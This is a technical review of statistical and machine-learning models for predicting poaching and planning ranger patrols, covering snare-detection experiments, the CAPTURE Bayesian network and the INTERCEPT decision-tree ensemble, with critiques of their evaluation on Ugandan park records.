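The three methods give three different results for snaring. A manager who relied on finds per unit of effort would have concluded that snaring was falling. Critchlow and colleagues call such trends spurious, which is plausible because rangers do not patrol at random. However, nobody had an independent count of snares to check any of the methods. Critchlow and colleagues also take the lack of a trend in poaching as a sign that patrols were holding off rising demand for bushmeat and ivory, but the evidence for this is weak because it comes from one park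 with no comparison site.

Herders entered mostly in the north-west, loggers worked in the Maramagambo forest, and commercial poachers kept to lake edges and rivers. Snaring was widespread, with few obvious hotspots. Animal density helped to predict commercial poaching but not snaring, perhaps because a snare can stay set for days and so can work where there are few animals.

Landscape features had weak effects overall, and the part of the model that links neighbouring cells explained much of the pattern. The researchers concluded that the locations of recent activity were the best guide to future activity. The models also needed enough finds to fit, and 13 of the 84 attempts failed, usually for activities with fewer than ten records in a year.

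### Redirecting the patrols

Critchlow and a partly different team then tested whether rangers could use these patterns, in a trial published in 2017. Without extra staff or money, they encouraged patrols in Queen Elizabeth to go where the earlier records suggested illegal activity was likely. According to *Taking it for a Test Drive*, by Gholami, Ford and colleagues, the team selected three areas, involving nine patrol posts, and aimed to maximise the signs of illegal activity rangers saw per kilometre. Detections rose significantly in two of the three areas.

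The University of York announced the result in *Poaching patrol* (2016), whose full title credits the new methods with a decrease in illegal activities, but the trial measured detections, which increased. *Wildlife Crimefighting Breakthrough*, the announcement by the partner organisation WCS, more accurately describes the result as an improvement in detection.

If finds per kilometre rise after rangers change their routes, the new routes probably pass more signs of illegal activity. But a before-and-after comparison alone cannot rule out a change of season, a real rise in poaching, or rangers searching harder because they are in a trial. Comparing the results with those from posts that keep their old routes during the same months would help to exclude these explanations. Measuring whether poaching has fallen is harder still. Dobson, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting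 deterrence from patrol data* that studies of deterrence can rarely include control areas, because only patrols discover the crimes.

Gholami, Ford and colleagues also note that neither Critchlow study reported standard predictive scores such as precision and recall. Readers therefore cannot use the published results to rank the ecologists' model against the game theorists' models.

### How detection rises with effort

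The simplest detection curve assumes that each further kilometre has the same chance of revealing a snare that rangers have not yet found. After *E* kilometres, the probability of having found it is

p(E) = 1 − exp(−βE)

where β measures how effective the search is. The curve starts at zero and flattens as it approaches 1. *Expand or better manage protected areas* (2025), a study of how snaring affects extinction risk, uses this curve for rangers who move at random, and credits it to work by Hauser and McCarthy in 2009. Dobson and colleagues write it as 1 − (1 − z)ᴱ, where *z* is the chance of detection per unit of effort. The two are the same if β = −ln(1 − z).

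With β at 0.11 per kilometre, rangers have a 20% chance of finding a given snare after walking 2 km, 42% after 5 km and 67% after 10 km. The quarterly average in Queen Elizabeth is roughly 2 km. If a cell has a 30% chance of holding one snare and rangers walk that distance without finding any, the chance falls only to 26%.

The curve also lets a modeller separate presence from detection when a cell has only one label per period, as in Critchlow and colleagues' yearly grid. If 30% of cells hold a snare, rangers will find one in 3% of the cells where they walk 1 km and in 20% of those where they walk 10 km, and the modeller can estimate β from the difference. However, rangers may have walked further where they expected poachers, so the modeller has to assume that lightly and heavily patrolled cells are otherwise alike after allowing for their features and neighbours.

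### Planted snares

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by setting harmless snares themselves and counting how many the searchers find. For *Experimental estimation of snare detectability for robust threat monitoring*, O'Kelly, Rowcliffe and colleagues (2018) did this in Keo Seima Wildlife Sanctuary in eastern Cambodia. Teams that included local people, chosen where possible for their hunting experience, set 115 string snares or lines of snares in 22 plots of 1 square kilometre. Two other teams then searched each plot separately, walking about 2 km each time and leaving what they found in place.

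A search found 20% of the snares on average. Searchers found more snares in dense evergreen forest than in the more open mixed forest, although the researchers had expected the dense forest to hide them better. Difficult ground may have forced the people setting snares and the people looking for them onto the same paths.

*Experimentally assessing the effect of search effort on snare detectability* (Ibbett, Milner-Gulland, Beale and four other researchers, 2020) describes an experiment in the same sanctuary. The researchers planted 886 single snares in smaller plots of 0.25 square kilometres and had teams of three search each plot three times, for between 15 and 90 minutes. Detection rose steadily with search time, while habitat and season had no clear effect. Individual skill mattered a great deal, with three searchers making more than 40% of all the finds.

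In *Securing Protected Areas*, van Doormaal (2020) describes placing 166 imitation snares in 4.15 square kilometres of South African savannah where rangers regularly looked for real ones. The rangers were not told about the experiment. For comparison, volunteers, who did know about it, walked systematic patterns. A snare counted as available for detection if it lay within 10 metres of the searchers' path.

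| Experiment | Search | Share of snares found |
|---|---|---|
| O'Kelly and colleagues | 2 km in 1 km², mixed forest | 15% |
| O'Kelly and colleagues | 2 km in 1 km², evergreen forest | 26% |
| Ibbett and colleagues | 15 minutes in 0.25 km² | 8% |
| Ibbett and colleagues | 60 minutes (about 2 km) in 0.25 km² | 20% |
| Ibbett and colleagues | 90 minutes in 0.25 km² | 30% |
| van Doormaal | Rangers' usual sweeps | 19% of those within 10 m |
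| van Doormaal | Volunteers walking a zigzag | 45% of those within 10 m |
| van Doormaal | Volunteers walking nested squares | 42% of those within 10 m |

Ibbett and colleagues call their rate of around 20% comparable to the earlier Cambodian one at similar effort. However, their teams walked the same distance in a quarter of the area, so they needed four times the effort per square kilometre for a similar result.

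The South African rangers did far worse than their 19% suggests, reporting only 5 of the 166 snares (3%) on 20 usual sweeps totalling 102 km. With β at 0.11, the value that fits the first Cambodian experiment, the exponential curve would predict more than 90% for that much walking in so small an area. The difference is partly because the sweeps covered only 22% of the ground, whereas the curve assumes that searchers wander at random. A value of β measured in one place therefore cannot be assumed to hold in another.

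Directing the rangers to dense clusters of snares did not help them spot a larger share of the snares they passed. They reported 4 of the 27 within range. The volunteers' higher rates may be partly due to their systematic routes, but the volunteers also knew there were snares to find, and van Doormaal suspects they had better morale than rangers who had done the job for years.

Planted snares can also test the repeated-visit method, because their true number is known. In O'Kelly and colleagues' experiment, the first teams found 21 snares and the second teams 25, with 11 in common. The second teams found 52% of the snares the first teams had found, but only 22% of all the snares. A model that used these overlaps estimated detection at 48% and the number of snares at 2 per plot. The true figures were 20% and 5.2. A model that used only the two counts came closer, with estimates of 28% and 3.4,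 though with wide margins of error.

Some snares are easier to spot than others, and different teams tend to look in the same places. Both effects make the results of the second visit match those of the first too often, so the model underestimates how many snares searchers miss. Ibbett and colleagues saw the same pattern: searchers found 17% of snares that no earlier team had found, 33% of those that one team had found and 54% of those that two had. Trampled vegetation may have helped the later teams. An occupancy model that ignores these effects still corrects for missed snares, but not by enough.

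### Poachers who do not react

The ecologists' model gives each cell a probability of illegal activity, but it does not represent poachers' choices or describe how they would respond if rangers moved. A manager who sends every patrol to last year's hotspots has to assume that the poachers will stay there. Xu, Perrault and colleagues make this objection to predictions based only on historical patterns in *Game Theory on the Ground*. Critchlow and colleagues, who were aware of the problem, saw commercial poaching decline in the south of the park, where patrol effort had greatly increased. They advised rangers to keep visiting quiet areas in case activity moved.

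Occupancy models can include a response to patrols. In *Are ranger patrols effective in reducing poaching-related threats within protected areas?*, Moore, Mulindahabi and colleagues (2018) used one to estimate how often signs of poaching appeared at or disappeared from sites in Nyungwe National Park, Rwanda. They estimated that signs had a 7% yearly chance of disappearing from a site without ranger visits and a 57% chance with 50 visits. This is only a statistical association, and it could partly reflect rangers removing snares. The model does not describe what poachers want or where they go instead, which a patrol planner would need to know.

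The ecologists' model separated illegal activity in a cell from rangers' detection of it. So did CAPTURE, the game theorists' two-layer network for the same park, but several of its successors were trained directly on whether rangers had found anything. Kong and colleagues returned to an occupancy likelihood in 2025. Critchlow and colleagues also modelled snaring separately from the hunting of elephants, hippos and buffalo, whereas in the PAWS data described earlier, any sign of poaching gives a cell the same label.

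## CAPTURE, a dynamic Bayesian network with hidden attacks

CAPTURE combined the game theorists' and the ecologists' approaches. Like SUQR, it adds up weighted features of each cell, and like the ecologists' model, it keeps attacks separate from finds. Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues fitted it to twelve years of records from Queen Elizabeth park in *CAPTURE* (2016). Critchlow, Plumptre and Beale from the ecologists' team co-wrote the paper.

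Nguyen and colleagues rejected three assumptions that PAWS had taken from SUQR. SUQR treats the rangers' finds as a complete record of attacks. It also treats each period separately, as if where poachers went last season doesn't affect where they go next. Finally, it predicts each cell's share of the attacks, which rangers can't convert into a number of attacks without knowing how many poachers there are, and they don't know this. The researchers also wanted to use more features than the three or four that SUQR normally used.

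### Two layers

For each cell and period *t*, the model has an attack variable aₜ, which is 1 if poachers attacked the cell and 0 if they did not. This variable is hidden, meaning nobody observes it directly. The record oₜ is 1 if rangers found a sign of poaching, 0 if they patrolled and found nothing, and −1 if they did not patrol. The cell's coverage in the period is cₜ.

The attack layer gives the probability of an attack as

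P(aₜ = 1) = exp(z) ÷ (1 + exp(z))

z = λ₀ + λₐaₜ₋₁ + λ꜀cₜ + λ₁x₁ + … + λ₇x₇

where x₁ to x₇ are animal density, slope, habitat, plant growth, and the distances to rivers, roads and villages. The λs are weights that the researchers estimate. The detection layer gives the probability that rangers find a sign if there was an attack:

P(oₜ = 1 if aₜ = 1) = cₜ × exp(v) ÷ (1 + exp(v))

v = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₇x₇

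The first factor is the chance that rangers are present, and the rest is the chance that they notice something if they are. Terrain affects both the attack and detection layers, since a steep slope may deter poachers and also make snares harder to spot. The model rules out false finds, so the chance of a find is the chance of an attack times the chance of detecting it. It treats a cell with one snare the same as a cell with twenty.

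In an invented example, the constant and the landscape features in a cell's attack layer add up to −2. The weights are 4.27 on a past attack and −1.40 on coverage, as Nguyen and colleagues estimated from one set of records. At a coverage of 0.5, the chance of an attack is 6% if poachers stayed away last period and 83% if they attacked. If rangers in the cell notice signs of an attack 40% of the time, they detect 20% of attacks at this coverage. The chance that rangers find an attack is therefore about 1% in the first case and 17% in the second.

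A Bayesian network is a set of uncertain quantities linked by arrows that show which depends directly on which. It is dynamic if the same set repeats in every period, with arrows running from one period to the next. CAPTURE has one such arrow, from last period's attack to this period's attack. Since the past attack is hidden, the model must first estimate how likely it was. Suppose the invented cell had a 40% chance of attack last period, with the same chance of detection.

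| What rangers did last period | Chance that poachers attacked then | Chance of attack this period |
|---|---|---|
| Patrolled and found a sign | 100% | 83% |
| Did not patrol | 40% | 37% |
| Patrolled and found nothing | 35% | 33% |

If rangers found an attack in the previous period, the chance of an attack this period more than doubles. An unsuccessful search hardly lowers that chance, because rangers miss four attacks in five.

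CAPTURE has no arrows between neighbouring cells. Gholami and colleagues criticise this in *Taking it for a Test Drive* and also object that using one set of weights for the whole park ignores local differences in how poachers behave. The first objection has some merit, because links between neighbouring cells had explained much of the pattern in Critchlow and colleagues' model of the same park.

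### What remains of quantal response

The attack layer is a quantal response model with only two options, in which a poacher either attacks a cell, with subjective utility *z*, or stays away, with utility zero. Subjective utility is therefore still a weighted sum, and the probability of attack still rises smoothly with it.

Unlike SUQR, CAPTURE has no competition between cells. SUQR's probabilities add up to 1 over the whole park, so a change in one cell affects all the others. In the earlier three-cell example, moving rangers from A to C lowered B's share of attacks from 33% to 25%, although coverage in B stayed the same. In CAPTURE, the same move would not change the chance of an attack on B.

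The model therefore doesn't need the number of poachers. Its attack probabilities add up to the expected number of attacked cells, which can change from season to season. But for the same reason, CAPTURE cannot represent poachers who move. If extra patrols make an attack on A less likely, the model predicts fewer attacks overall, even if in reality the poachers would go to B instead.

### Estimating attacks that nobody saw

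If researchers knew where the attacks had been, they could fit each layer separately by fairly standard methods. If they knew the weights, they could calculate where the attacks had probably been. They know neither, so they use expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between the two problems:

1. The researchers choose starting values for all the weights.
2. With these weights, they calculate the probability of an attack in every cell and period, given everything the rangers recorded in that cell. A find makes the probability 1. For a period without a patrol, the calculation relies on the cell's features and its records from other periods.
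3. They look for new weights that fit these probabilities best. A cell with a 35% chance of attack counts as 35% of an attacked cell and 65% of a quiet one.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights settle.

Each round adjusts the weights so that the rangers' records are at least as probable as before. However, the weights may settle on values that no small change can improve, even though much better ones exist. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran the procedure from 20 starting points, for 50 rounds each.

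They found two ways to save time. In step 3, the quantity to maximise is the sum of two parts, one involving only the detection weights and the other only the attack weights, so they split each round in two. They update the detection weights, recalculate the probabilities of attack, and then update the attack weights using the improved detection layer. The attack part is also concave, like SUQR's log-likelihood, which makes it easy to maximise. Splitting the rounds cut the average training time from 1,419 minutes to 333, with no loss of accuracy.

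The other time saving comes from starting on a coarser grid. Neighbouring cells tend to be alike, so weights that suit large cells should nearly suit small ones. The researchers merged the 1 km cells into 4 km by 4 km cells and ran 40 rounds from each of the 20 starting points. They then ran 10 more rounds on the original grid from the five best results. This reduced the average time by a third, to 222 minutes. Counting cells and rounds, the procedure involves about a tenth of the work, so one might expect a larger reduction.

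Training all 64 versions of the model for the historical test one after another would have taken about 63 days without these methods and 10 days with both. Kar and colleagues report that CAPTURE took about six hours to run, which they considered too slow for rangers in Uganda, who have limited computing power.

### The historical test

Nguyen and colleagues used records from 2003 to 2014. Like Critchlow and colleagues, they separated commercial poaching of large animals from other poaching, and they divided the year into two dry and two rainy seasons of three months each. This gave eight categories. In each one, they trained the model on four years of records and tested it on the fifth, then moved the window forward a year. The test years ran from 2007 to 2014, so each category had eight tests.

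| Model | Average AUC, commercial poaching | Average AUC, other poaching |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTURE | 0.7475 | 0.74 |
| CAPTURE with a coarse start | 0.74 | 0.725 |
| CAPTURE without time dependence | 0.71 | 0.7125 |
| Support vector machine | 0.5925 | 0.5075 |
| SUQR | 0.575 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression | 0.5725 | 0.56 |

SUQR had done well in the laboratory but was only a little better than guessing on real records. Its average AUC for a single season was at most 0.62, compared with at least 0.70 for CAPTURE. The coarse start reduced accuracy only slightly on average, but it lowered the AUC for commercial poaching in the second dry season from 0.73 to 0.67.

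Removing CAPTURE's dependence on past attacks lowers its score by 0.04 on commercial poaching and 0.03 on other poaching, roughly a fifth of its lead over SUQR in each case. The logistic formula doesn't explain the rest of the lead, because ordinary logistic regression did no better than SUQR. Most of the improvement therefore most likely comes from the detection layer, although the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the larger set of features.

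The number of finds limits the precision of these averages. Critchlow and colleagues' counts for the same park average about five records of commercial poaching per season each year, and about 31 of other poaching. With five positives, an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.13. Averaging over 32 tests would reduce this to about 0.02 if the tests were independent. CAPTURE's lead over SUQR is much larger than that, and Nguyen and colleagues found it statistically significant. The smaller gain from time dependence could be due more to chance, though it appears for both types of poaching and in every season.

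### What the weights say about poachers

Nguyen and colleagues give a full set of attack weights for one category, non-commercial poaching in the first dry season, from 2011.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Attack in the previous period | 4.27 |
| Distance from towns | 1.88 |
| Plant growth | 1.46 |
| Animal density | 0.36 |
| Habitat | 0.33 |
| Distance from water | −0.78 |
| Patrol coverage | −1.40 |
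| Distance from roads | −1.97 |
| Slope | −2.96 |

According to these weights, poachers prefer flat ground near roads and water but away from towns, and tend to return to places they have attacked before. An attack in the previous period multiplies the odds of a new one by about 70. Each category contains only one season a year, so the previous period seems to be the same season a year earlier. If so, the weight describes poachers returning to the same places year after year, rather than a snare left in place for a few weeks. It could also reflect some lasting attraction of the cell that the seven features omit.

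The weight on animal density is small, which fits Critchlow and colleagues' finding that density did not help to predict snaring.

The patrol weight in another category, non-commercial poaching in the second dry season, changed greatly from year to year. The last column shows how a 0.1 increase in coverage changes the odds of an attack.

| Year | Patrol weight | Change in the odds of an attack |
|---|---|---|
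| 2009 | −10.69 | −66% |
| 2010 | −4.35 | −35% |
| 2011 | −0.70 | −7% |
| 2012 | −2.21 | −20% |
| 2013 | −1.78 | −16% |
| 2014 | −17.39 | −82% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that patrols influenced poachers more in 2014 than in 2013, and call their result the first real-world evidence that patrols affect poachers' behaviour. An unstable fit seems a better explanation for the swings. Each model is trained on four years of records, and consecutive models share three of those years. Replacing a single year would have to outweigh the three shared years to move the weight from −1.78 to −17.39. Poachers could have reacted that strongly to some change in enforcement, but the researchers do not identify one.

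There are also statistical reasons to expect large swings. At the average rate in Critchlow and colleagues' records, four seasons would contain about 120 finds, from which the model must estimate 18 weights. If rangers happen to find nothing in the few cells with the highest coverage, a more negative patrol weight always improves the fit slightly, so a handful of records can change the estimate a lot. The fits for two consecutive years may also have converged to different solutions, despite the 20 starting points.

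All six values of the weight are negative, though their sizes vary. But the detection layer can produce a negative weight even if poachers ignore the rangers. In that layer, the chance of detection rises in proportion to coverage, which would be correct if coverage were exactly the probability that rangers are present. Kar and colleagues explain that coverage in the ranger records means patrol effort, and that extra effort in the same cell usually brings diminishing returns.

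Suppose poachers attack 20% of cells regardless of patrols. Rangers detect 16% of attacks where coverage is 0.2 and, because of diminishing returns, only 50% where it is 0.8. A detection layer that is correct at the lower coverage will predict 64% at the higher one. Rangers then find fewer attacks than predicted, and the attack layer can fit this shortfall only by lowering the chance of an attack in well-patrolled cells from 20% to about 16%. This takes a patrol weight of about −0.5, not far from the estimate for 2011. Later researchers looked for deterrence more directly, with regressions on past patrol effort.

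### The patrol planner

CAPTURE also includes a patrol planner, for which the size of the patrol weight makes a practical difference. The planner calculates the expected loss in each cell from attacks that rangers fail to detect, then spreads a fixed amount of coverage over the park to minimize the total.

Coverage reduces the loss by deterring some attacks and detecting some of the rest. In the invented cell, after a patrol that found nothing, the chance of an attack is 39% if rangers now stay away and 33% at a coverage of 0.5. At that coverage, rangers would also detect a fifth of the remaining attacks, which leaves a 26% chance of an undetected one. About half of the benefit therefore comes from deterrence. With the 2011 patrol weight of −0.70, the same coverage would lower the chance of an attack only to 36%. With the 2014 weight of −17.39, the chance would fall to less than 0.1%, and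 a planner would conclude that moderate coverage stops poaching almost completely.

For a single period, the loss in each cell depends only on that cell's coverage. Nguyen and colleagues approximate each cell's loss curve with short straight lines, which lets standard optimisation software find a nearly optimal plan. Planning several periods together is harder, because preventing an attack now also makes later attacks less likely. They use a general-purpose solver for this. *Predicting Poaching for Wildlife Protection* (Fang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) proposes a greedy method as another way to speed up the planning.

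In simulations of Queen Elizabeth park, CAPTURE's plans did better than the rangers' actual patrols, the cautious Maximin plan and plans based on SUQR. CAPTURE gave more coverage to areas with many animals, in the south-west and the middle of the park. However, the simulated poachers behaved according to CAPTURE's own model, so its plans were bound to have an advantage. The earlier simulations of PAWS-Learn had the same weakness.

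### Why good scores did not make good forecasts

The attack layer uses patrol coverage in the current period. For a historical test, the records show where rangers went in the test year. Next season's coverage is not yet known, and Gholami and colleagues conclude that CAPTURE cannot predict future attacks. It can still estimate the likely attacks under a proposed patrol plan, which is how the planner uses it. That estimate depends on the accuracy of the patrol weight and applies only if rangers follow the plan.

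Kar and colleagues add that poachers may not know the current patrols either, and so may rely on what they saw earlier. They replaced current coverage in the attack layer with coverage from the previous period. Unlike the original, this version, CAPTURE-PCov, can make forecasts. They scored the attack layer by itself, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had concentrated on predicting what rangers would find.

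A model can predict finds well while being wrong about attacks. CAPTURE is trained to make the rangers' records probable, and it calculates the probability of a find by multiplying the probabilities from its two layers. Suppose the attack layer gives every cell a probability of 1. The predicted chance of a find is then the chance of detection, which is higher where rangers patrol more and signs are easy to see. Such a model could rank finds better than chance without containing any information about poachers. Kar and colleagues found that CAPTURE sometimes gave 80% of cells an attack probability of almost 100%, which is close to this example.

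CAPTURE has two further variants. CAPTURE-PCov-LB replaces the detection layer with the ecologists' exponential detection curve, which leaves less room for error because it has only one number to estimate. CAPTURE-DKHO also lowers the appeal of cells that are hard to reach. The table shows the Lee-Liu score for attacks and AUPR for finds, in tests on 2014 and 2015.

| Version | Attacks, 2014 | Attacks, 2015 | Finds, 2014 | Finds, 2015 |
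|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTURE | 3.52 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| CAPTURE-PCov | 1.29 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| CAPTURE-PCov-LB | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| CAPTURE-DKHO | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Attacks predicted everywhere | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

CAPTURE-PCov-LB had the lowest score for attacks in both years, lower than the score from predicting an attack everywhere. But it had the highest score for finds in 2014 and tied for the highest in 2015, so choosing a version by its score for finds would have meant choosing the worst one at predicting attacks.

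The original model was also inconsistent. Its recall and Lee-Liu scores imply that it flagged about 4% of cells in 2014 and 37% in 2015. Kar and colleagues partly blame a change in how rangers collected data in 2015, which made that year hard to predict from earlier ones.

The attack layers may contain a little more information than their scores suggest. If they contained none, the scores for finds should be close to those in the last row, which come from patrol effort alone, but the scores for finds are well above those. The cut-off may be part of the problem. Kar and colleagues counted a cell as a predicted attack if its probability was at least the average for all cells. This choice affects the Lee-Liu score but not AUPR. A version of CAPTURE could therefore rank cells fairly well and still flag far too many of them.

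Rangers could not have settled the matter from published field results. Nguyen and colleagues announced a test in Queen Elizabeth for early 2016, but a year later Kar and colleagues called the trial of their own model, INTERCEPT, the first field test of any model of poachers' behaviour. By then INTERCEPT, using a vote of five decision trees, had predicted attacks better than CAPTURE in both test years.

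## INTERCEPT, a vote of five decision trees

Kar and colleagues built INTERCEPT after failing to repair CAPTURE. One of the failed variants, CAPTURE-DKHO, was meant to give hard-to-reach cells a low chance of attack. It replaced a cell's habitat score σ, which is high in difficult terrain, with −σe^σ, so a score of 1 becomes −2.7 and a score of 3 becomes −60. But training still set the weight on this number, and a weight near zero would cancel the penalty.

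They concluded that a model should learn where attacks happen separately from where rangers detect them. INTERCEPT, short for Interpretable Classification Ensemble to Protect Threatened Species, therefore does not model utilities or hidden attacks. It classifies cells as attacked or not attacked, using an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several simpler predictors, here decision trees. The researchers were sceptical at first that trees would predict well.

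### How a tree splits the park

A decision tree sorts cells by a series of yes-or-no tests on their features. To build one, software tries each feature with many cut-offs and keeps the test that best separates cells with poaching signs from cells without them. It then repeats the search within each group, and stops when the groups become too small or further tests improve the separation too little.

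Suppose rangers have found signs of poaching in 20 of 100 cells. The best test might be whether a cell lies within 2 km of a river. Among the riverside cells, the best test might then be whether the ground is steep.

| Group | Cells | Cells with signs | Tree's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 km from a river | 60 | 4 | Not attacked |
| Within 2 km, steep | 20 | 2 | Not attacked |
| Within 2 km, gently sloping | 20 | 14 | Attacked |

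A common measure of a group's mixture is 2p(1 − p), where *p* is the share of cells with signs. It is 0 if all the cells are alike and 0.5 if they are evenly mixed. The invented park starts at 0.32. The river test lowers the average to 0.27, and the slope test lowers it to 0.19.

In this tree, slope matters only near rivers. CAPTURE's weighted sum cannot represent that, because a gentle slope adds the same amount to a cell's score whether or not the cell is near a river. Kar and colleagues think this flexibility helped the trees learn from few finds.

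A tree normally treats a false alarm and a missed attack as equally bad, so it flags a group if more than half of its cells had signs. Some false alarms, however, are probably attacks that the rangers overlooked. Kar and colleagues therefore also trained trees with a smaller penalty *c* for each false alarm, while a missed attack still cost 1. Flagging a group then costs c(1 − p) per cell and leaving it unflagged costs *p*, so the tree should flag the group if

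p > c ÷ (1 + c)

With a penalty of 0.6, the threshold falls from 50% to 37.5%. With 0.9, it is about 47%.

### BoostIT and hot spots

Criminologists have long observed that crime concentrates in hot spots. A tree's sharp cut-offs tend to break the map into small fragments instead, because two neighbouring cells can fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. Kar and colleagues' algorithm, BoostIT, gives the tree information about a cell's neighbours:

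1. It trains an ordinary tree and uses it to classify every cell.
2. It counts how many of the cells next to each cell the tree has flagged. If there are at least α of them, the cell gets a new feature, "near a predicted hot spot".
3. It trains a new tree on the original features plus the new one.
4. It can then recalculate the hot spots from the new tree's predictions and repeat the process.

In the invented park, a steep riverside cell borders three flagged cells. The first tree rejects it because of its slope. But with α set to 2, the cell counts as near a hot spot, and the second tree may learn that steep cells near hot spots often had signs of poaching. The count of flagged neighbours uses predictions rather than ranger records, so it also works where nobody has patrolled those cells.

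One round of BoostIT made the trees flag more attacks but also raise more false alarms. In the 2014 test, recall rose from 36% to between 45% and 55%, depending on α, while precision fell from 14% to 12% or 13%. In 2015, recall rose from 38% to at least 50%, and precision fell from 39% to between 30% and 35%.

### The vote

INTERCEPT combines a plain tree, two BoostIT trees with α set to 2 and 3, and two trees with false-alarm penalties of 0.6 and 0.9. It flags a cell when at least three of the five trees flag it. Kar and colleagues also tried ensembles that flag a cell if any tree does, or only if all of them do. The table gives results for the best five-tree ensemble under each rule in the 2015 test. The last column is calculated from recall and the Lee-Liu score.

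| Trees that must agree | Precision | Recall | Lee-Liu score | Share of cells flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 23% | 68% | 2.13 | 22% |
| Three of five | 63% | 41% | 3.46 | 5% |
| All five | 89% | 16% | 1.97 | 1% |

The first rule might suit a park with plenty of rangers, since it misses the fewest attacks. Queen Elizabeth lacks the staff to search a fifth of its cells on every alert, so Kar and colleagues chose the majority rule.

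The vote improved the 2014 results much more, raising the Lee-Liu score to 5.83. None of the individually scored trees, plain or BoostIT, got above 2.23. The ensemble flagged 3.5% of cells, half as many as the plain tree, but found more of the attacks.

This is hard to reconcile with how often the trees agreed. Kar and colleagues compared the plain tree and the two BoostIT trees in pairs, and each pair disagreed on 97 to 118 of 2,211 cells. If these counts come from the 2014 test, all three trees flagged at least 110 cells, and INTERCEPT should have flagged those cells too, because three votes of five are a majority. Its scores imply that it flagged only about 77. The disagreement counts fit the 2015 scores no better, so perhaps they come from another set of cells, or the trees in the vote differed from those scored separately.

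### Rules that managers could read

Kar and colleagues write that the authorities would not have tested INTERCEPT in the field if they had been unable to interpret it. To understand one of CAPTURE's attack predictions, a manager has to consider ten weights and a constant together. A tree classifies a cell by a short chain of tests, such as "within 2 km of a river and gently sloping", and somebody who knows the park can judge whether the chain makes sense. The researchers limited the ensemble to five trees so that each prediction would involve at most five such rules. A specialist from the Wildlife Conservation Society checked the trees and their predictions during development.

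The rules are a little less transparent than this suggests. If a BoostIT tree flags a cell because it is near a predicted hot spot, readers also need to know why an earlier tree flagged the neighbouring cells. A sensible rule may also reflect the behaviour of rangers instead of poachers. For instance, "close to a patrol post" could predict finds because rangers search there more. Outsiders cannot check for such rules because a confidentiality agreement prevented Kar and colleagues from publishing even one example tree.

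### What a classifier leaves out

SUQR and CAPTURE model a poacher's choice, so a patrol planner can change the coverage and calculate how the chance of an attack responds. A decision tree doesn't model that choice. It can use patrol effort as a feature, but its prediction then changes in jumps. If it splits cells at 1 km of effort, increasing effort from 0.9 km to 1.1 km may change the prediction from attack to no attack, while increasing it from 1.1 km to 10 km changes nothing. A planner that relied on such a tree would assign just over 1 km of patrol effort to every cell.

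Planning software therefore had to change along with the predictions. Xu and Ford (2017), in *Optimal Patrol Planning for Green Security Games with Black-Box Attackers*, explain that earlier planners mostly relied on a specific model of boundedly rational choice and did not work with machine-learning predictors. Their planner, OPERA, treats the predictor as a black box and looks for feasible routes that perform well given its predictions. It also makes the routes as unpredictable as it can, in case poachers watch some of the rangers' movements.

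INTERCEPT also gives each cell one label for the whole training period, so a find from 2004 counts as much as one from last year, and the forecast does not distinguish between seasons. Gholami (2019), in *Predicting and Planning against Real-world Adversaries*, adds that INTERCEPT assumes rangers detect all poaching, which biases its predictions.

The long training period partly makes up for this. Suppose poachers attack a cell every year and rangers have a 20% chance of finding a sign each year. A label based on one year would be wrong 80% of the time, but one based on eleven years only 9% of the time. The reduced penalties for false alarms also help a little. Neither method uses patrol effort, though, so a cell that rangers searched once and one they searched every month can both have the label "not attacked". Kar and colleagues tried giving more weight to cells with more patrol effort,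 but the resulting tree did worse than the plain one.

### Forty-one models on two test years

Kar and colleagues compared 193 versions of 41 models, using records from Queen Elizabeth park. They trained the models on data from 2003 to 2013 and tested them on 2014, then added 2014 to the training data and tested them on 2015. The table gives Lee-Liu scores for predicted attacks.

| Model | 2014 | 2015 |
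|---|---|---|
| INTERCEPT | 5.83 | 3.46 |
| CAPTURE | 3.52 | 1.08 |
| CAPTURE-PCov | 1.29 | 0.87 |
| Best single BoostIT tree | 2.23 | 2.45 |
| Plain decision tree | 1.80 | 2.01 |
| Tree weighted by patrol effort | 1.01 | 1.42 |
| AdaBoost | 1.22 | 0.86 |
| Support vector machine | 1.18 | 0.72 |
| Attacks predicted everywhere | 1.00 | 1.00 |

AdaBoost trains trees one after another, each time giving more weight to the cells that earlier trees got wrong. Logistic regression has no score because it predicted no attacks.

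INTERCEPT's score was 1.7 times CAPTURE's in 2014 and 3.2 times in 2015, though Kar and colleagues give the second figure as about 3.5. Its score was 4.5 and 4.0 times CAPTURE-PCov's in those years. CAPTURE-PCov is the fairer comparison for a forecast, because the original CAPTURE requires data on the current period's patrols.

In 2014, only the vote put decision trees ahead of CAPTURE. The plain tree and all the single BoostIT trees scored well below CAPTURE that year, although Kar and colleagues present the overall result as a victory for decision trees over complex models of behaviour. The vote's gain is puzzling given the reported agreement between the trees.

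These figures, calculated from the published precision, recall and Lee-Liu scores and scaled to 1,000 test cells, show what the results mean for rangers.

| Per 1,000 cells | Cells with finds | Flagged by INTERCEPT | Of these, correct | Flagged by CAPTURE | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 28 | 35 | 13 | 43 | 11 |
| 2015 | 75 | 49 | 31 | 367 | 47 |

INTERCEPT and CAPTURE performed fairly similarly in 2014. In a test of about 2,200 cells, INTERCEPT would have found roughly four more attacked cells than CAPTURE while flagging about 20 fewer cells overall. In 2015, CAPTURE found 1.5 times as many attacks as INTERCEPT, but only by flagging more than a third of the park.

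### How fair was the comparison?

The 2015 result depends heavily on the use of CAPTURE's average probability as its cut-off, which flagged far more cells than INTERCEPT's voting rule did. If Kar and colleagues had let CAPTURE flag only as many cells as INTERCEPT, starting with those it rated most likely, its precision would probably have been higher and its recall lower. Which model would then have scored better can't be determined from the published scores.

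They also scored CAPTURE's attack layer rather than its predictions of finds, where it had done well. Yet they had only finds to check the attack layer against. If rangers miss most attacks, a correct attack layer should flag many cells where they found nothing. INTERCEPT learned directly from finds, so the test suits it better.

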